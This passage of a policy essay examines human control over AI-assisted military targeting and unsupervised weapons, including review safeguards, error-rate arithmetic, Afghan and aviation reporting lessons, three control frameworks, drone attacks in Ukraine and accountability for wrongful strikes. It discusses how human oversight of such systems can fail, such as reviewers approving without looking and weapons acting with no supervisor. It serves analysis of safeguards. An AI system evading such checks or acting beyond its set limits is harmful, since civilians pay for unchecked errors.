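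A rule of this kind combines the useful parts of the theories. It requires the attack to respond to a moral reason, as tracking does, and it sets a deadline for the feedback. Institutional control can therefore be defined precisely enough to check whether an institution has met the standard, although most supporters of institutional control have not defined it that way. The operator's standard is just as vague until somebody sets a number or a test for "adequate" information and "meaningful" control.

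Specific rules cover only the changes someone foresaw. An armed force could have a hundred such rules and still attack a wedding because nobody wrote one about weddings. The institution therefore also has to give people the time and authority to stop an attack for reasons the rules don't list. These people may be analysts at headquarters, but in a fast-moving attack they may have to be the operators.

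Control also does not guarantee that attacks are right. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and achieve them. By this definition, Israeli commanders were in control if they chose how many civilians an attack could kill and the army stayed within those numbers. A standard for institutional control protects civilians only if its goals include obeying the law and people outside the chain of command can check the results. Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. A general may control the weapons while a parliament that cannot see the strike records has little control over the general.

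## What would an institution have to build, and does it work?

An armed force that accepted a precise standard of control would still have to build the means to meet it. Lawyers, engineers and former officers have proposed safeguards for every stage, from the design of a system to the review of each strike, but most remain proposals. The best evidence on whether such safeguards work comes from two older efforts: safety reporting in civil aviation and NATO's attempt to kill fewer civilians in Afghanistan.

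### Before use

The first safeguard is legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Zena Assaad and Jessica Dorsey, whose legal framework Perry World House published in November 2025, argue that one review before deployment is not enough for AI, because a learning system can change after the review and its users can find new purposes for it. Project Maven, for example, began as a tool for analysing video, and operators later turned it into a targeting tool. A change of use should therefore trigger a new review. But Assaad and Dorsey accept that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle have passed a legal review, so this safeguard does little to stop an army from misusing a lawful tool.

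Testing addresses the software's own mistakes, but it can reveal that a system is unreliable more easily than it can establish that one is reliable. Engineers run the system against realistic targets, decoys and bystanders, ideally with someone playing an enemy who tries to fool it. If the system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it gets fewer than one attack in 1,000 wrong, they need about 3,000 trials without a mistake, and they may have to repeat many of them after a major software change. The result also applies only to conditions like those of the trials, and Assaad and Dorsey consider it almost impossible to assemble data that cover every aspect of a battlefield.

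A certificate could record which software version, kinds of target and terrain the tests covered. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, add that the armed force, not the supplier, should decide when to install an update and should be able to return to an earlier version. Even a beneficial update can change which mistakes a system makes, so operators who know its weaknesses have to relearn them. Wei and Shu also want a fallback for situations the certificate does not cover. Their design is conceptual, and they report no experiment.

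Studies such as the one at West Point support training against automation bias only indirectly, and a short course might do harm. Exercises in which the software is sometimes wrong seem more promising because reviewers would learn when to doubt it.

### In planning

A commander can make mistakes less likely by giving a weapon a smaller task. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* lists limits on the area, the category of target and the period of use. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (Van Diggelen, 2023) suggests confining armed ground robots to open battlefields and banning them in towns. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for and attacks enemy radars, has a built-in two-hour time limit. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van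 Burken and Abbass, 2025) explains that the user therefore has to predict conditions only two hours ahead.

A rough calculation shows how much a time limit can reduce the risk of a mistake. Suppose a weapon mistakes one civilian truck in 100 for a missile launcher, and five civilian trucks an hour pass through its search area. In two hours it encounters ten trucks, and the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. In 24 hours it encounters 120, and the chance rises to about 70%. Limiting the number of attacks caps how many wrong targets the weapon can hit, so a weapon that may attack only once can hit at most one wrong truck, even if its makers badly underestimated its error rate.

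The best evidence that limits save lives comes from Afghanistan, although those limits applied to soldiers and pilots, not software. In 2008 international forces there caused 828 civilian deaths. General Stanley McChrystal, who took command of the NATO-led force (ISAF) in 2009, restricted air strikes. In August 2010 his successor, General David Petraeus, required troops to establish that no civilians were present before using air strikes or artillery, except in self-defence. War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*, by Christopher Kolenda, who advised three ISAF commanders, reports that by 2012 the reforms had reduced ISAF-caused civilian deaths by 69%.

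Kolenda finds no sustained rise in troop deaths under such limits, although critics argue that they get soldiers killed. Adjusted for force size, troop deaths in ground fighting were 7% lower in 2012 than in 2006, before the first of these orders was issued. They rose sharply in 2009, which Kolenda attributes to newly arrived troops fighting their way into Taliban strongholds. Petraeus also removed extra restrictions that some commanders had added to McChrystal's, so the rules became stricter about protecting civilians while burdening troops less.

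Kolenda had helped recommend the reforms. Several other things changed at the same time, including training and the collection of data on civilian deaths, and foreign troops began to withdraw in 2011. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Recounting the dead*, a summary of a study of ISAF's figures for 2010 to 2013, reports that the fall was uneven across regions and tactics. Close air support still caused the largest share of the deaths. The Afghan figures are good evidence that an army can kill far fewer civilians without losing more of its own soldiers, but they do not show which measure achieved this.

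They may also transfer poorly to a war between major armies. ISAF's commanders wanted the support of Afghan civilians, which gave them a military reason for restraint, and the Taliban had no air force. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), a study that Congress ordered, found American commands unprepared to deal with civilian harm in a high-intensity war.

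### During an attack

The proposals for this stage are meant to give reviewers a real chance of stopping a wrong attack:

| Safeguard | How it works and who runs it | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum review period | The commander sets a time per target, and the software blocks approval until it has passed | Haste | Indirect: time pressure strengthens automation bias |
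| Independent second source | Intelligence staff obtain evidence that the software did not use, such as new drone footage | Errors that the reviewer and the software share | One case: in 1999 a second aircraft found civilians in a convoy that NATO was attacking |
| Visible uncertainty | Developers display the age and reliability of the evidence beside each recommendation | Old or weak data that looks solid | Mixed: simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust |
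| Freedom to reject | The commander makes refusal as easy as approval and does not hold it against the reviewer | Pressure to produce targets | Indirect: an Israeli officer described superiors shouting for more targets |
| Authority to suspend | A named officer can stop using the system after a suspicious error | A fault that would cause further wrong attacks | Suggestive: a Patriot shot down a second friendly aircraft within two weeks of the first |

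Armed forces adopted this software to move faster, and a minimum review period gives up some of that speed. The loss is small for a building, which staff can review days in advance. Air defence would be exempt. The hard cases are targets such as a truck that may be a launcher and will be gone in ten minutes. If reviewers must take five of those minutes, some launchers will escape. Commanders should decide beforehand how many escapes they can accept, because under fire they will be tempted to waive the rule.

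A reviewer can also wait out the five minutes and then approve the target without looking at it, and the log would still show full compliance. To measure the quality of review, a headquarters could add known errors to the queue, such as a hospital labelled as a barracks, and count how many the reviewers reject. Airports test their X-ray screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. The planted files would need a technical lock so that they could never reach a weapon.

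Showing the uncertainty on screen at Minab would have taken little effort. A line giving the date of the last picture might have prompted someone to request a new one. The wording needs care, though, because people may react differently to "a 95% chance of being right" than to "a 5% chance of being wrong".

Whether people use the freedom to reject a target or the authority to suspend a system depends on the consequences. If analysts have to explain each rejected target to an angry superior, few will reject many. Wei and Shu therefore want reviewers to be able to refuse a recommendation without disrupting the rest of the work, and want ambiguous cases to go automatically to a more senior person. An officer will also hesitate to suspend a system if the headquarters cannot work without it. Wei and Shu would make each AI model replaceable, with a slower fallback ready. Their main concern is a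 supplier that withdraws its model, but the same preparation would make it easier to switch off a faulty one. Keeping the fallback ready costs money, because staff have to keep practising it.

### After an attack

The American military said it had no way of knowing whether specific strikes had used AI, which means it lacked a log of that use. A useful log would record the model's version, the instructions it received, the rules it triggered, what people changed and the outcome. Wei and Shu include all of these in their design. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, argues that the records must also support independent review, because internal record-keeping alone does not make anyone accountable.

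A log cannot show whom a bomb hit, so someone has to investigate, and the American record of doing so is poor. McNerney and colleagues interviewed more than 80 officials, officers and aid workers and studied reports of past incidents. They found that the military treated each investigation as a separate event, shared the results with few people and often took a long time. Even those involved in a strike often never saw the findings. Investigations also carried a stigma of wrongdoing, which discouraged people from treating them as a way to learn. The staff who assessed reports of civilian casualties were often junior and had no formal training for the work.

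Between 2015 and 2017, outside sources alerted the Pentagon to 58% of the civilian casualties it identified. If outside counts are right, it still missed many. Tritten (2022), in *Military Ordered to Overhaul Effort to Prevent Civilian Casualties After Botched Airstrikes*, reports that the Pentagon counted 21 civilian casualties in Syria in 2019, while Airwars counted at least 490. McNerney described Airwars' procedures as "very rigorous" and the military's as flawed by comparison. If an armed force plans to correct its software from experience but detects only a small fraction of its mistakes, its engineers will conclude that the system works well and leave it alone.

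ISAF's experience suggests that a military can learn from its strikes without large resources. Every Casualty's *How civilian casualties were "tracked" in Afghanistan* explains that in 2008 ISAF set up a small office, with little planning and few resources, to collect reports from the field and check allegations. According to *Recounting the Dead*, the study of ISAF's figures, a larger team replaced it in 2011 and passed lessons into the training of troops before they deployed. The lessons therefore reached the people who would carry out the next operations, which rarely happened with the later investigations.

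In 2022 the Pentagon tried to make this kind of work permanent. Its action plan contained more than a hundred steps over four fiscal years, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict and the Stimson Center (2024), which built a framework to track whether the department was on schedule. The framework measures whether officials complete the steps, not whether fewer civilians die. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes the practical core of the plan, which included real-time mapping of where civilians were and deeper analysis of risks before an attack. Current and former officials told Allam that these policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. Their claim is plausible, but the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, before it could produce much evidence.

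*Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that all the top commanders Hegseth polled in 2025 wanted to keep the programme intact. Their answers lend little support to the objection that such programmes distract soldiers from fighting. Hegseth gutted the programme anyway, and by August 2026 the department was considering a partial restoration. The programme was politically vulnerable because one defence secretary had created it and the next could remove it. Congress could make it harder to abolish by writing its main duties and posts into law.

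### Lessons from aviation

Civil aviation has gone further than any armed force in making people report their mistakes. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) works in steps:

1. A pilot, mechanic, air traffic controller or other professional reports a safety problem within 72 hours of becoming aware of it.
2. The employer passes the report to the authorities within another 72 hours.
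3. If the employer's analysis finds a risk, it sends the authorities preliminary results and any planned remedy within 30 days of the first report, and final results normally within three months.
4. The employer carries out the remedy, monitors whether it works and tells its staff.

Authorities may not use the reports to assign blame, and employers may not punish people for what they report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or a serious disregard of an obvious risk. This approach, known as a *just culture*, rests on the idea that people will hide honest mistakes if they can be punished for reporting them.

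The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) found that reports to the central database rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, more than the growth in air traffic would explain. The reports also became more complete. The accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights, but it had been falling since 2014, before the regulation applied, and the Commission drew no firm conclusion about whether the regulation had reduced accidents.

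More worryingly, analysis and follow-up did not seem to improve. National authorities complained that collecting and processing reports left little time to study them. At a workshop, 23 of 25 industry representatives did not find it clear what happened to a report after they sent it in. Fewer than half of the participants had taken corrective action because of the analysis, although almost all used it for other purposes such as training. This is a mild form of paper compliance, in which organisations file reports and the database grows but the hazards may remain. An armed force that copied the regulation would do better to require fewer reports and fund more people to act on them.

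Protection for people who report problems was also uneven. Each country had to name a body to enforce it, but EU Monitor records that the Commission identified 11 countries that had not. The Commission opened legal cases against them. It could therefore at least see the failure and respond, whereas a defence ministry that ignores its own reporting rules usually faces no outside authority with the legal power to do so.

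Cost is a weak objection to a military version. The Commission estimated that the regulation cost the aviation industry about €15.3 million in 2018 and national authorities €7.7 million a year, with about three extra full-time staff per country. It estimated the benefits at 1.14 times the costs, so benefits an eighth smaller would not have covered the costs. An armed force might spend more to secure its records, but the cost would still be small compared with the price of its weapons.

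Near-miss reporting is the idea that transfers best to targeting, where a near miss is a wrong target that someone rejects before the attack. An analyst who finds that the software has marked a school as a barracks could report the error at once. Engineers could learn from these reports where the software goes wrong, without anyone having to die first. Rejecting a target would also be recognised as useful work, which might ease the pressure to approve.

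Reporting of actual harm transfers less well from aviation to the military. A pilot notices an engine failure and may die from it, so pilots have both the knowledge and a personal reason to report. An analyst who approves a strike on the wrong house may never find out. The 72-hour limit begins when someone becomes aware of the problem, so for many wrong strikes it would never begin. A military system would also need reports from outside, including from victims' families and groups such as Airwars.

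Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. European countries share their aviation safety reports in one database, with the names removed, so that airlines can learn from each other's faults. If an armed force shared reports of faults in its targeting software this way, it could show an enemy how to deceive the software. It could still give the reports to inspectors with security clearance and to allies who use the same software. It could also publish how many faults it has found and how many it has fixed. The need to keep the details secret is a poor reason to conceal those totals.

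### Three packages

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published by Breaking Defense, Annett and Giordano of the US National Defense University propose a single design that combines safeguards. They argue that a human who approves only the final strike is involved too late, and that requiring human approval for every earlier step makes the system too slow. They would instead translate the commander's intent into constraints and weights that continuously guide the software.

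The approach borrows from the mathematics of signals. Each part of the system's behaviour has a frequency *f*, which measures how often it changes. The mission and the rules of engagement change rarely, while reactions to new sensor readings change from second to second. *A(f)* represents what the system would do by itself. A weighting *W(f)* strengthens or weakens each part to produce the actual behaviour, much as an equaliser adjusts bass and treble. For drones guarding a convoy, the weighting might leave the instruction to stay near the road at full strength but weaken their tendency to chase new contacts near a town.

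A weighting that damps quick reactions to sudden changes could suppress the one that matters most, the reaction to families running into a target area. Annett and Giordano allow the weights to vary with context, but the system must then recognise the context, which is the hard part. A ban on attacking hospitals is absolute and should not be one weight among others. Annett and Giordano do not explain how to choose the weights, and they report no test.

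Assaad and Dorsey's framework is less mathematical and covers more of the institution. It divides a system's life into planning, design, development and deployment, and attaches legal and technical duties to each. For example, designers must make it possible to examine the system's reasoning, and operators must be trained in both the software and their legal responsibilities. People must also be able to question or override the system at each stage of targeting. But the framework gives few numbers or deadlines, so a ministry could assign every task and still do most of them badly.

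The third package, by van Diggelen and colleagues, comes partly from the Dutch research institute TNO. It consists of five patterns for dividing work between people and machines, each with a condition that people must meet:

- **Real-time control:** one operator directs or supervises the machine and needs an accurate picture of the situation.
- **Shared real-time control:** a team, such as the crew of a Reaper drone, does this together, so its members have to combine what each of them knows.
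- **Prior control:** someone gives exact instructions in advance and has to foresee the conditions in which the machine will carry them out.
- **Goal-based control:** someone sets only a goal, and must also understand how the machine will pursue it.
- **Human-machine teaming:** people and machines coordinate when necessary, and the people need good grounds for trusting the machine.

Patterns later in the list demand more of the technology and make it harder to say who is responsible. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore want them used only for a compelling reason, such as jammed communications or a very fast attack. They wrote that teaming was not yet feasible, a judgement that predates the newest AI agents. They tested none of the patterns as a package, although the first two rest on established research into how operators keep track of a situation.

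| | Synthesized Command and Control | Layered legal framework | TNO's patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where control lies | In constraints and weights set before the operation | In duties at every stage of design and targeting | In a match between the task, the machine and what people can know |
| Person's role during an attack | Mostly none at individual decisions | Questions or overrides recommendations | Depends on the pattern |
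| Likeliest way to fail | The software misses a change that should alter its behaviour | Staff complete the procedures without checking the substance | Someone wrongly believes they have foreseen the conditions |

TNO's patterns are the most useful of the three for choosing a system, because a pattern is unsuitable if nobody can meet its condition, and that gives a commander a reason to refuse the system. The legal framework is better at finding duties that nobody has taken on, such as the check that Central Command's staff expected Maven to perform. Annett and Giordano's proposal might eventually help with machines too fast for people to supervise, but it needs testing before anyone relies on it.

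At Minab, all three packages would have depended on up-to-date information about the school. A constraint against attacking schools would have had no effect while the database listed the school as a naval building, and a planner could have felt sure of the conditions at the site and been wrong. The legal framework requires people to validate the target, but a reviewer using the same outdated file could have validated the school as a target. None of the three packages gives an inspector outside the armed force the power to open the file and compare it with a new photograph.

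## Can a weapon that no one supervises be under human control?

Most safeguards proposed for the moment of attack need someone supervising the weapon. An off-the-loop weapon has no supervisor, so any human control over it has to come from what people do before launch. Armed forces want these weapons partly because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator. Two attacks in the war in Ukraine have reportedly involved them.

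### Two attacks in Ukraine

In 2024 Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front line near Bakhmut to attack whatever they found there. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) summarises a New Scientist interview about the test with the quadcopters' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. People chose the area, and the software searched it, picked out objects and attacked them, with no video feed or other link to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. The people who later sent piloted drones over the area concluded that the attack had killed "a couple of soldiers" and hit a truck.

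The evidence for this is weak. It comes from the man who makes the drones, and Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) repeats his account with the caveat "if true". Nobody watched the attack as it happened. The later flights could show dead soldiers, but on a front line something else might have killed them.

Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial, according to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown that drones are more effective with a human in the loop, but the company may have had other reasons to stop. Ukraine bans fully autonomous final targeting of people, although it is unclear whether the ban applied in 2024. Officials have talked to defence companies about relaxing it.

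The second attack is better documented. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had sent the drone to that gas station and that its software selected the final target near the end of the flight. Developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and never reached the tanks.

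Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts believe nobody was steering the drones. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer on board and read its contents, which included terrain images for navigation and code showing what kinds of target the software could recognise.

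Reporters photographed the same kind of computer in the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what it was. The newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. There is therefore good evidence that Russia has drones of this kind, but the account of what this one did in its last seconds relies on statements from Ukrainian officials and experts.

It is also unclear whether an operator would have saved anyone. With a working video link, an operator might have seen people nearby and turned away, or might have flown round the building and hit the propane tanks, which could have killed more people. The software had far less freedom here than in the Ukrainian test, and people made the most dangerous decision, to attack a gas station in a city, before launch.

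### Limits set before launch

Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people can control a weapon they do not watch. Wood holds that a machine only runs a process people set up and never decides anything itself. People therefore control the weapon if they understand that process well enough to foresee its results and have ruled out enough of the bad ones.

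Some limits are physical. A drone that carries one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and a drone with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. The people who deploy the weapon choose where and when it operates, and can program it to switch off an hour after launch. They also define what counts as a target by specifying which sensors must agree, how high the software's confidence must be, and which markings rule out an attack.

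Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A force that knows this can keep the weapon away from building sites and farmland, or send it out at night, when farmers are unlikely to be on their vehicles but enemy tanks may still be deployed. If the weapon hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood holds that it was still under control, because the person who sent it knew and accepted the risk. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing similarly accepts the risk that civilians are inside.

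This conflicts with the tracking condition, under which a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons. Wood answers with the example of an office thermostat set to 72°F. A colleague who falls ill in cool rooms comes to visit, which is a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat cannot respond to it. Wood thinks it would be odd to call the thermostat out of control. Its owner controls it but has forgotten about the colleague. Similarly, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun but uses it with criminal negligence.

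The gun example makes meaningful control too easy to have. If a person who fires blindly has it, so does almost everybody who launches a weapon. Elsewhere Wood requires the person who deploys the weapon to be competent, which means being able to foresee reasonably well what the weapon will do and knowing how to limit it. The blind shooter fails this standard, and it is the better of the two because an armed force can fail it as well.

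Wood also distinguishes *will-extending* from *will-offloading* systems. A system extends a person's will if it carries out a goal the person has already chosen. A person offloads their will if they defer to the machine about what to do. A soldier who decides to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square and sends an autonomous weapon to do it has extended their will. An analyst who approves whatever a decision-support system recommends has offloaded theirs, even though the analyst is in the loop and the soldier is not.

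Wood's reason is the order of events. Whoever launches an unsupervised weapon has to think about targets and bystanders beforehand, knowing there will be no second chance. The analyst starts work after the machine has produced its output, which then influences all of the analyst's later thinking. Wood accepts that good design and training can prevent this.

The experiments on automation bias support what Wood says about the analyst. Wood's claim about the soldier is weaker, because nothing forces anyone to think before a launch. A tired planner can reuse yesterday's settings. A commander can also pick the grid square because a decision-support system recommended it, and the unsupervised weapon then carries out a decision the commander had already left to that system. Wood assumes that armed forces act in good faith, but planners acting in good faith can still be careless. The distinction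 is useful for judging how people used a system on a particular day, but less useful for sorting weapons into acceptable and unacceptable kinds.

### Mines, shells and homing missiles

Wood argues that if control had to last until impact, anti-tank mines, long-range artillery and fire-and-forget missiles, which need no guidance from the operator after launch, would all be morally suspect. Some munitions already recognise targets the way Wood's example does. The Brimstone missile, for example, uses radar to match a tank's profile.

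The comparison does show that people accept some gap between the last human act and the harm. The weapons differ in what that gap leaves open:

| Weapon | What people settle beforehand | What they leave open | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell | The aim point | Who is there when it lands | Seconds or minutes |
| Fire-and-forget missile | Usually the particular target | Whether anything changes around the target | Seconds or minutes |
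| Anti-tank mine | The exact place, and how heavy a vehicle sets it off | Which vehicle sets it off, and when | Up to years |
| Quadcopters near Bakhmut | The area | What they attack, where and when | Probably less than an hour |
| Molniya at Zaporizhzhia | The gas station and the type of object | Which object, and the final approach | The last part of the flight |

Mines are the hardest comparison for Wood. Soldiers who lay a mine know exactly where it will explode, and no one knew that about the quadcopters. Yet more than 100 states have joined a 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, because a child can set one off as easily as a soldier can, and it stays armed after the soldiers have gone. A precise location did not protect civilians from either danger. The treaty does not ban anti-tank mines, which a tractor or a bus can set off but a person on foot normally cannot.

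Wood accepts that precautions must become more extensive as the time and distance between release and impact grow. A drone that searches for its own targets needs stricter limits than a shell, even if it flies for only an hour, because its target and the place and time of the strike are all undecided when it is released.

### Orders written in advance

A second group of authors accepts that some weapons cannot be supervised and would replace *control* with *command*. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, starts with speed. Some systems, such as defences against cyberattacks, act too fast for a person to follow. Others, such as an underwater vehicle that crosses an ocean for surveillance, act so slowly that nobody can keep paying attention. A swarm has too many parts for one person to oversee. In each case, people have to do the careful thinking at some time other than while the system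 is acting.

Devitt proposes an *advance control directive*, modelled on the *advance care directive* in medicine, in which people write down what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. People with the authority to command would settle what an autonomous system may do in future situations, in consultation with experts and without time pressure. They would first have to learn, through trials, exercises and simulations, how the system behaves. A simulation could slow down a fast system so that people can work through each of its choices, or speed up a slow one to show them a month's choices in an afternoon. The people who approve the directive would remain responsible for what follows.

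The method helps make Wood's competence requirement practical, because a commander who has watched a weapon handle hundreds of simulated situations can foresee its behaviour better than one who has only read the manual. But Devitt does not set the legal limits or prohibitions that a particular weapon would need.

The medical comparison is also imperfect in two ways. A patient's directive governs only the patient's own body, while a commander's governs whether other people live. A doctor can also check whether the directive was meant for the patient's condition, but no one is present to make that check for an unsupervised weapon. The commander's directive therefore needs a default for unfamiliar situations, and the safest one is to hold fire.

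In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use the same phrase for a looser arrangement. They build on *mission command*, a practice with roots in the Prussian army, in which a commander states the purpose of a mission and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve that purpose. A machine would likewise act on its own within the commander's intent. They argue that this suits war better than constant supervision, because an enemy will attack the communication links that supervision depends on.

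Their own review shows how far machines are from filling a subordinate's role. It relies on a 2020 assessment, which found that machines could meet the principles of competence and risk acceptance but not mutual trust. The assessment gave a "yes and no" for shared understanding, the commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative. Simple tasks translate well into orders for a machine, but in more complex surroundings it is more likely to misread its orders and go beyond what the commander would accept. The assessment predates the newest AI, which interprets instructions much better, though that improvement creates another difficulty.

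Wood and Hepworth et al. both defend unsupervised machines, but for nearly opposite reasons. For Wood, people keep control because the machine contributes no judgement and people have settled everything that matters beforehand. Hepworth et al. appeal to mission command, which depends on the subordinate's judgement. A weapon that works out for itself what its commander would want may do so well, but the commander has then handed over part of the decision, which Wood calls offloading. Devitt's directive is closer to Wood's view because it lists permitted actions in advance. An inspector could check the directive before launch, but would find it much harder to check how a machine will interpret an intention.

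### One hour in an empty area

Suppose surveillance shows eight enemy tanks on a plain whose residents have all fled. A commander sends a weapon that may attack only objects with the radar profile and engine sound of a tank, within a square five kilometres across, for one hour. The weapon does not learn during the mission, and it carries four warheads.

The commander can come close to verifying the target here by verifying the whole category, although, as Sari objected, nobody can verify a target that the weapon has not yet found. If every object in the square that fits the profile is an enemy tank, then a judgement about all of them covers whichever one the weapon hits. The weapon cannot recognise bulldozers, but this does no harm because there are none in the square. The surveillance is recent, and if a family drives into the square, their car does not fit the profile, so they are in danger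 only if they come close to a tank.

The assumptions can fail even here. An armoured ambulance may look and sound like other armoured vehicles, and a weapon that relies on radar and microphones cannot detect the red cross painted on it. The law protects the ambulance, and it also protects a crew that surrenders, but the weapon cannot recognise a surrender. The commander could add a camera and a list of forbidden markings, as Wood suggests, or confirm beforehand that no ambulances are in the square. If the commander can do neither, the attack should wait or somebody should supervise it. With those precautions, a supervisor seems to add too little to justify ruling the attack out, and the commander has more control over the result than a gunner who shells the same plain.

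### A week in a town

Now suppose that the commander sends a group of drones to search a town for enemy fighters for a week, replacing them when their batteries run low. The drones no longer have a reliable profile to match. A tank is recognisable whatever its crew is doing, but whether a person in civilian clothes is a lawful target depends on what that person is doing at the time. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a policeman or a shopkeeper afraid of looters. A wounded fighter who can no longer resist looks much like one who is resting, but only the resting fighter may be attacked.

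A week is also long enough for the commander's information to become outdated. Residents may return, the front may move, or the two sides may agree to a ceasefire that no one can communicate to the drones. With the one-hour weapon, the danger would end within an hour of any such change.

Even a low error rate can kill many civilians when they far outnumber fighters. Suppose, generously, that the software recognises 99% of fighters and mistakes only one civilian in 1,000 for a fighter. The town has 200 fighters and 20,000 civilians, and the drones see everyone once a day and kill everyone they identify as a fighter. On the first day they kill 198 fighters and about 20 civilians. On the second day they kill the two remaining fighters and about 20 more civilians. By the end of the week they have killed all 200 fighters and about 140 civilians. The software's accuracy hasn't changed, but after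 the first day nearly everyone it attacks is a civilian because almost no fighters are left.

These figures are based on the assumption that mistakes are random and no new fighters arrive. A good test result is a poor guide to a long mission, because an error rate that harms no one on an empty plain means 20 deaths a day in the town, and no one is watching who could stop the drones partway through.

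### Can limits exclude the second case?

Wood would not defend the search of the town. Wood argues for narrow limits on time and area, excludes weapons that learn in the field, and requires the person who deploys a weapon to foresee its effects. No commander could foresee a week of encounters in a town, so the mission fails the last requirement. In the example, a one-day limit would have spared about 120 of the 140 civilians, and a rule against using such weapons in populated areas would have spared them all. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would also rule out the mission, as would the objection from dignity.

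This reply refutes the claim that no unsupervised weapon can be controlled. It also concedes a good deal, because it makes control depend on limits that somebody has to set and enforce. Kokhanovskyy mentions hardly any limit on the quadcopters other than an area. If the drones attacked everything they saw, the test was defensible only if someone had established that the area held nobody but enemy soldiers who were still fighting, and there is no public evidence that anyone did. Even narrow limits do not help much when the place is full of civilians. At Zaporizhzhia the operators had narrowed the target to one gas station, and the drone still killed three people beside it.

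Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, doubts that limits set beforehand can amount to control, partly because machine-learning systems adapt in real time and behave in ways their designers did not foresee. That is a good reason to forbid weapons that learn during a mission, as Wood does. It is less persuasive about software that stays fixed after testing, which can make mistakes but does not learn during use.

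The other part is harder to answer. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when a drone flies without a link, nobody can verify what it detected or attacked, even afterwards. Most attack drones destroy themselves, along with any record on board. The people who launched the Molniya probably knew less about its flight than the Ukrainians who opened the wreckage. An armed force in this position cannot tell whether the limits it set worked, so it has no feedback for correcting them.

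Rules could require a commander to send a piloted drone over the area after every unsupervised attack, as happened near Bakhmut, and to suspend further launches until someone has examined the pictures. This would be practical on a plain an hour later, but it might be impossible in a town behind enemy lines where radio signals are jammed, which is another reason to keep such weapons out of towns.

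The cases in between will cause most of the disputes, such as six hours instead of one, or a village at the edge of the square. A commander who has used the weapon safely for an hour will be tempted to try three, and each extension will look small. Fixed limits on time, area and type of target that the commander cannot waive would remove some of that temptation. Ukraine had such a rule, a ban on autonomous final targeting of people, but during the war its officials were discussing with drone makers how far to relax it.

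## Who can be held to account when control is shared across an institution?

Limits on time, area and targets restrain a commander only if somebody answers for breaking them. Answering for a strike can mean *legal liability*, where a court or tribunal imposes a punishment or orders compensation; *moral responsibility*, where a person deserves blame; or *organisational learning*, where the armed force finds out what went wrong and fixes it. One strike can lead to any of these without the others. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn that legal and moral responsibility may not coincide when AI takes part in value judgements.

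### One strike and five possible defendants

Suppose targeting software labels a cold-storage warehouse in a town as a missile depot. An operator approves the strike after 40 seconds, and the missile kills 30 people sheltering inside. Investigators later learn four things:

- The operator did not open that morning's drone footage, which showed families carrying bedding into the building.
- The commander had ordered 90 decisions an hour, and had received two reports that the software mistook cold stores for depots.
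- The official who approved the software for service had seen test results only from open country.
- The developer knew that refrigeration units confused the software, and left this out of the manual.

The strike broke the law on precautions, because the force had footage that would have revealed the families and nobody looked at it. But a breach by the force does not make any individual a war criminal. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) explains that a war crime requires someone to act "willfully", which usually means intentionally or recklessly. Under the ICRC's commentary, a person is reckless if they accept that a result may happen without being certain that it will. A person who never thinks about the result is only negligent.

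The Rome Statute sets a higher bar. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard, so the accused must mean to cause the result or be aware that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. Zamani (2025), in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, notes that the International Criminal Court's *Katanga* judgment excluded the mere acceptance of a risk. A court with a lower bar might therefore convict a reckless person whom the International Criminal Court would acquit.

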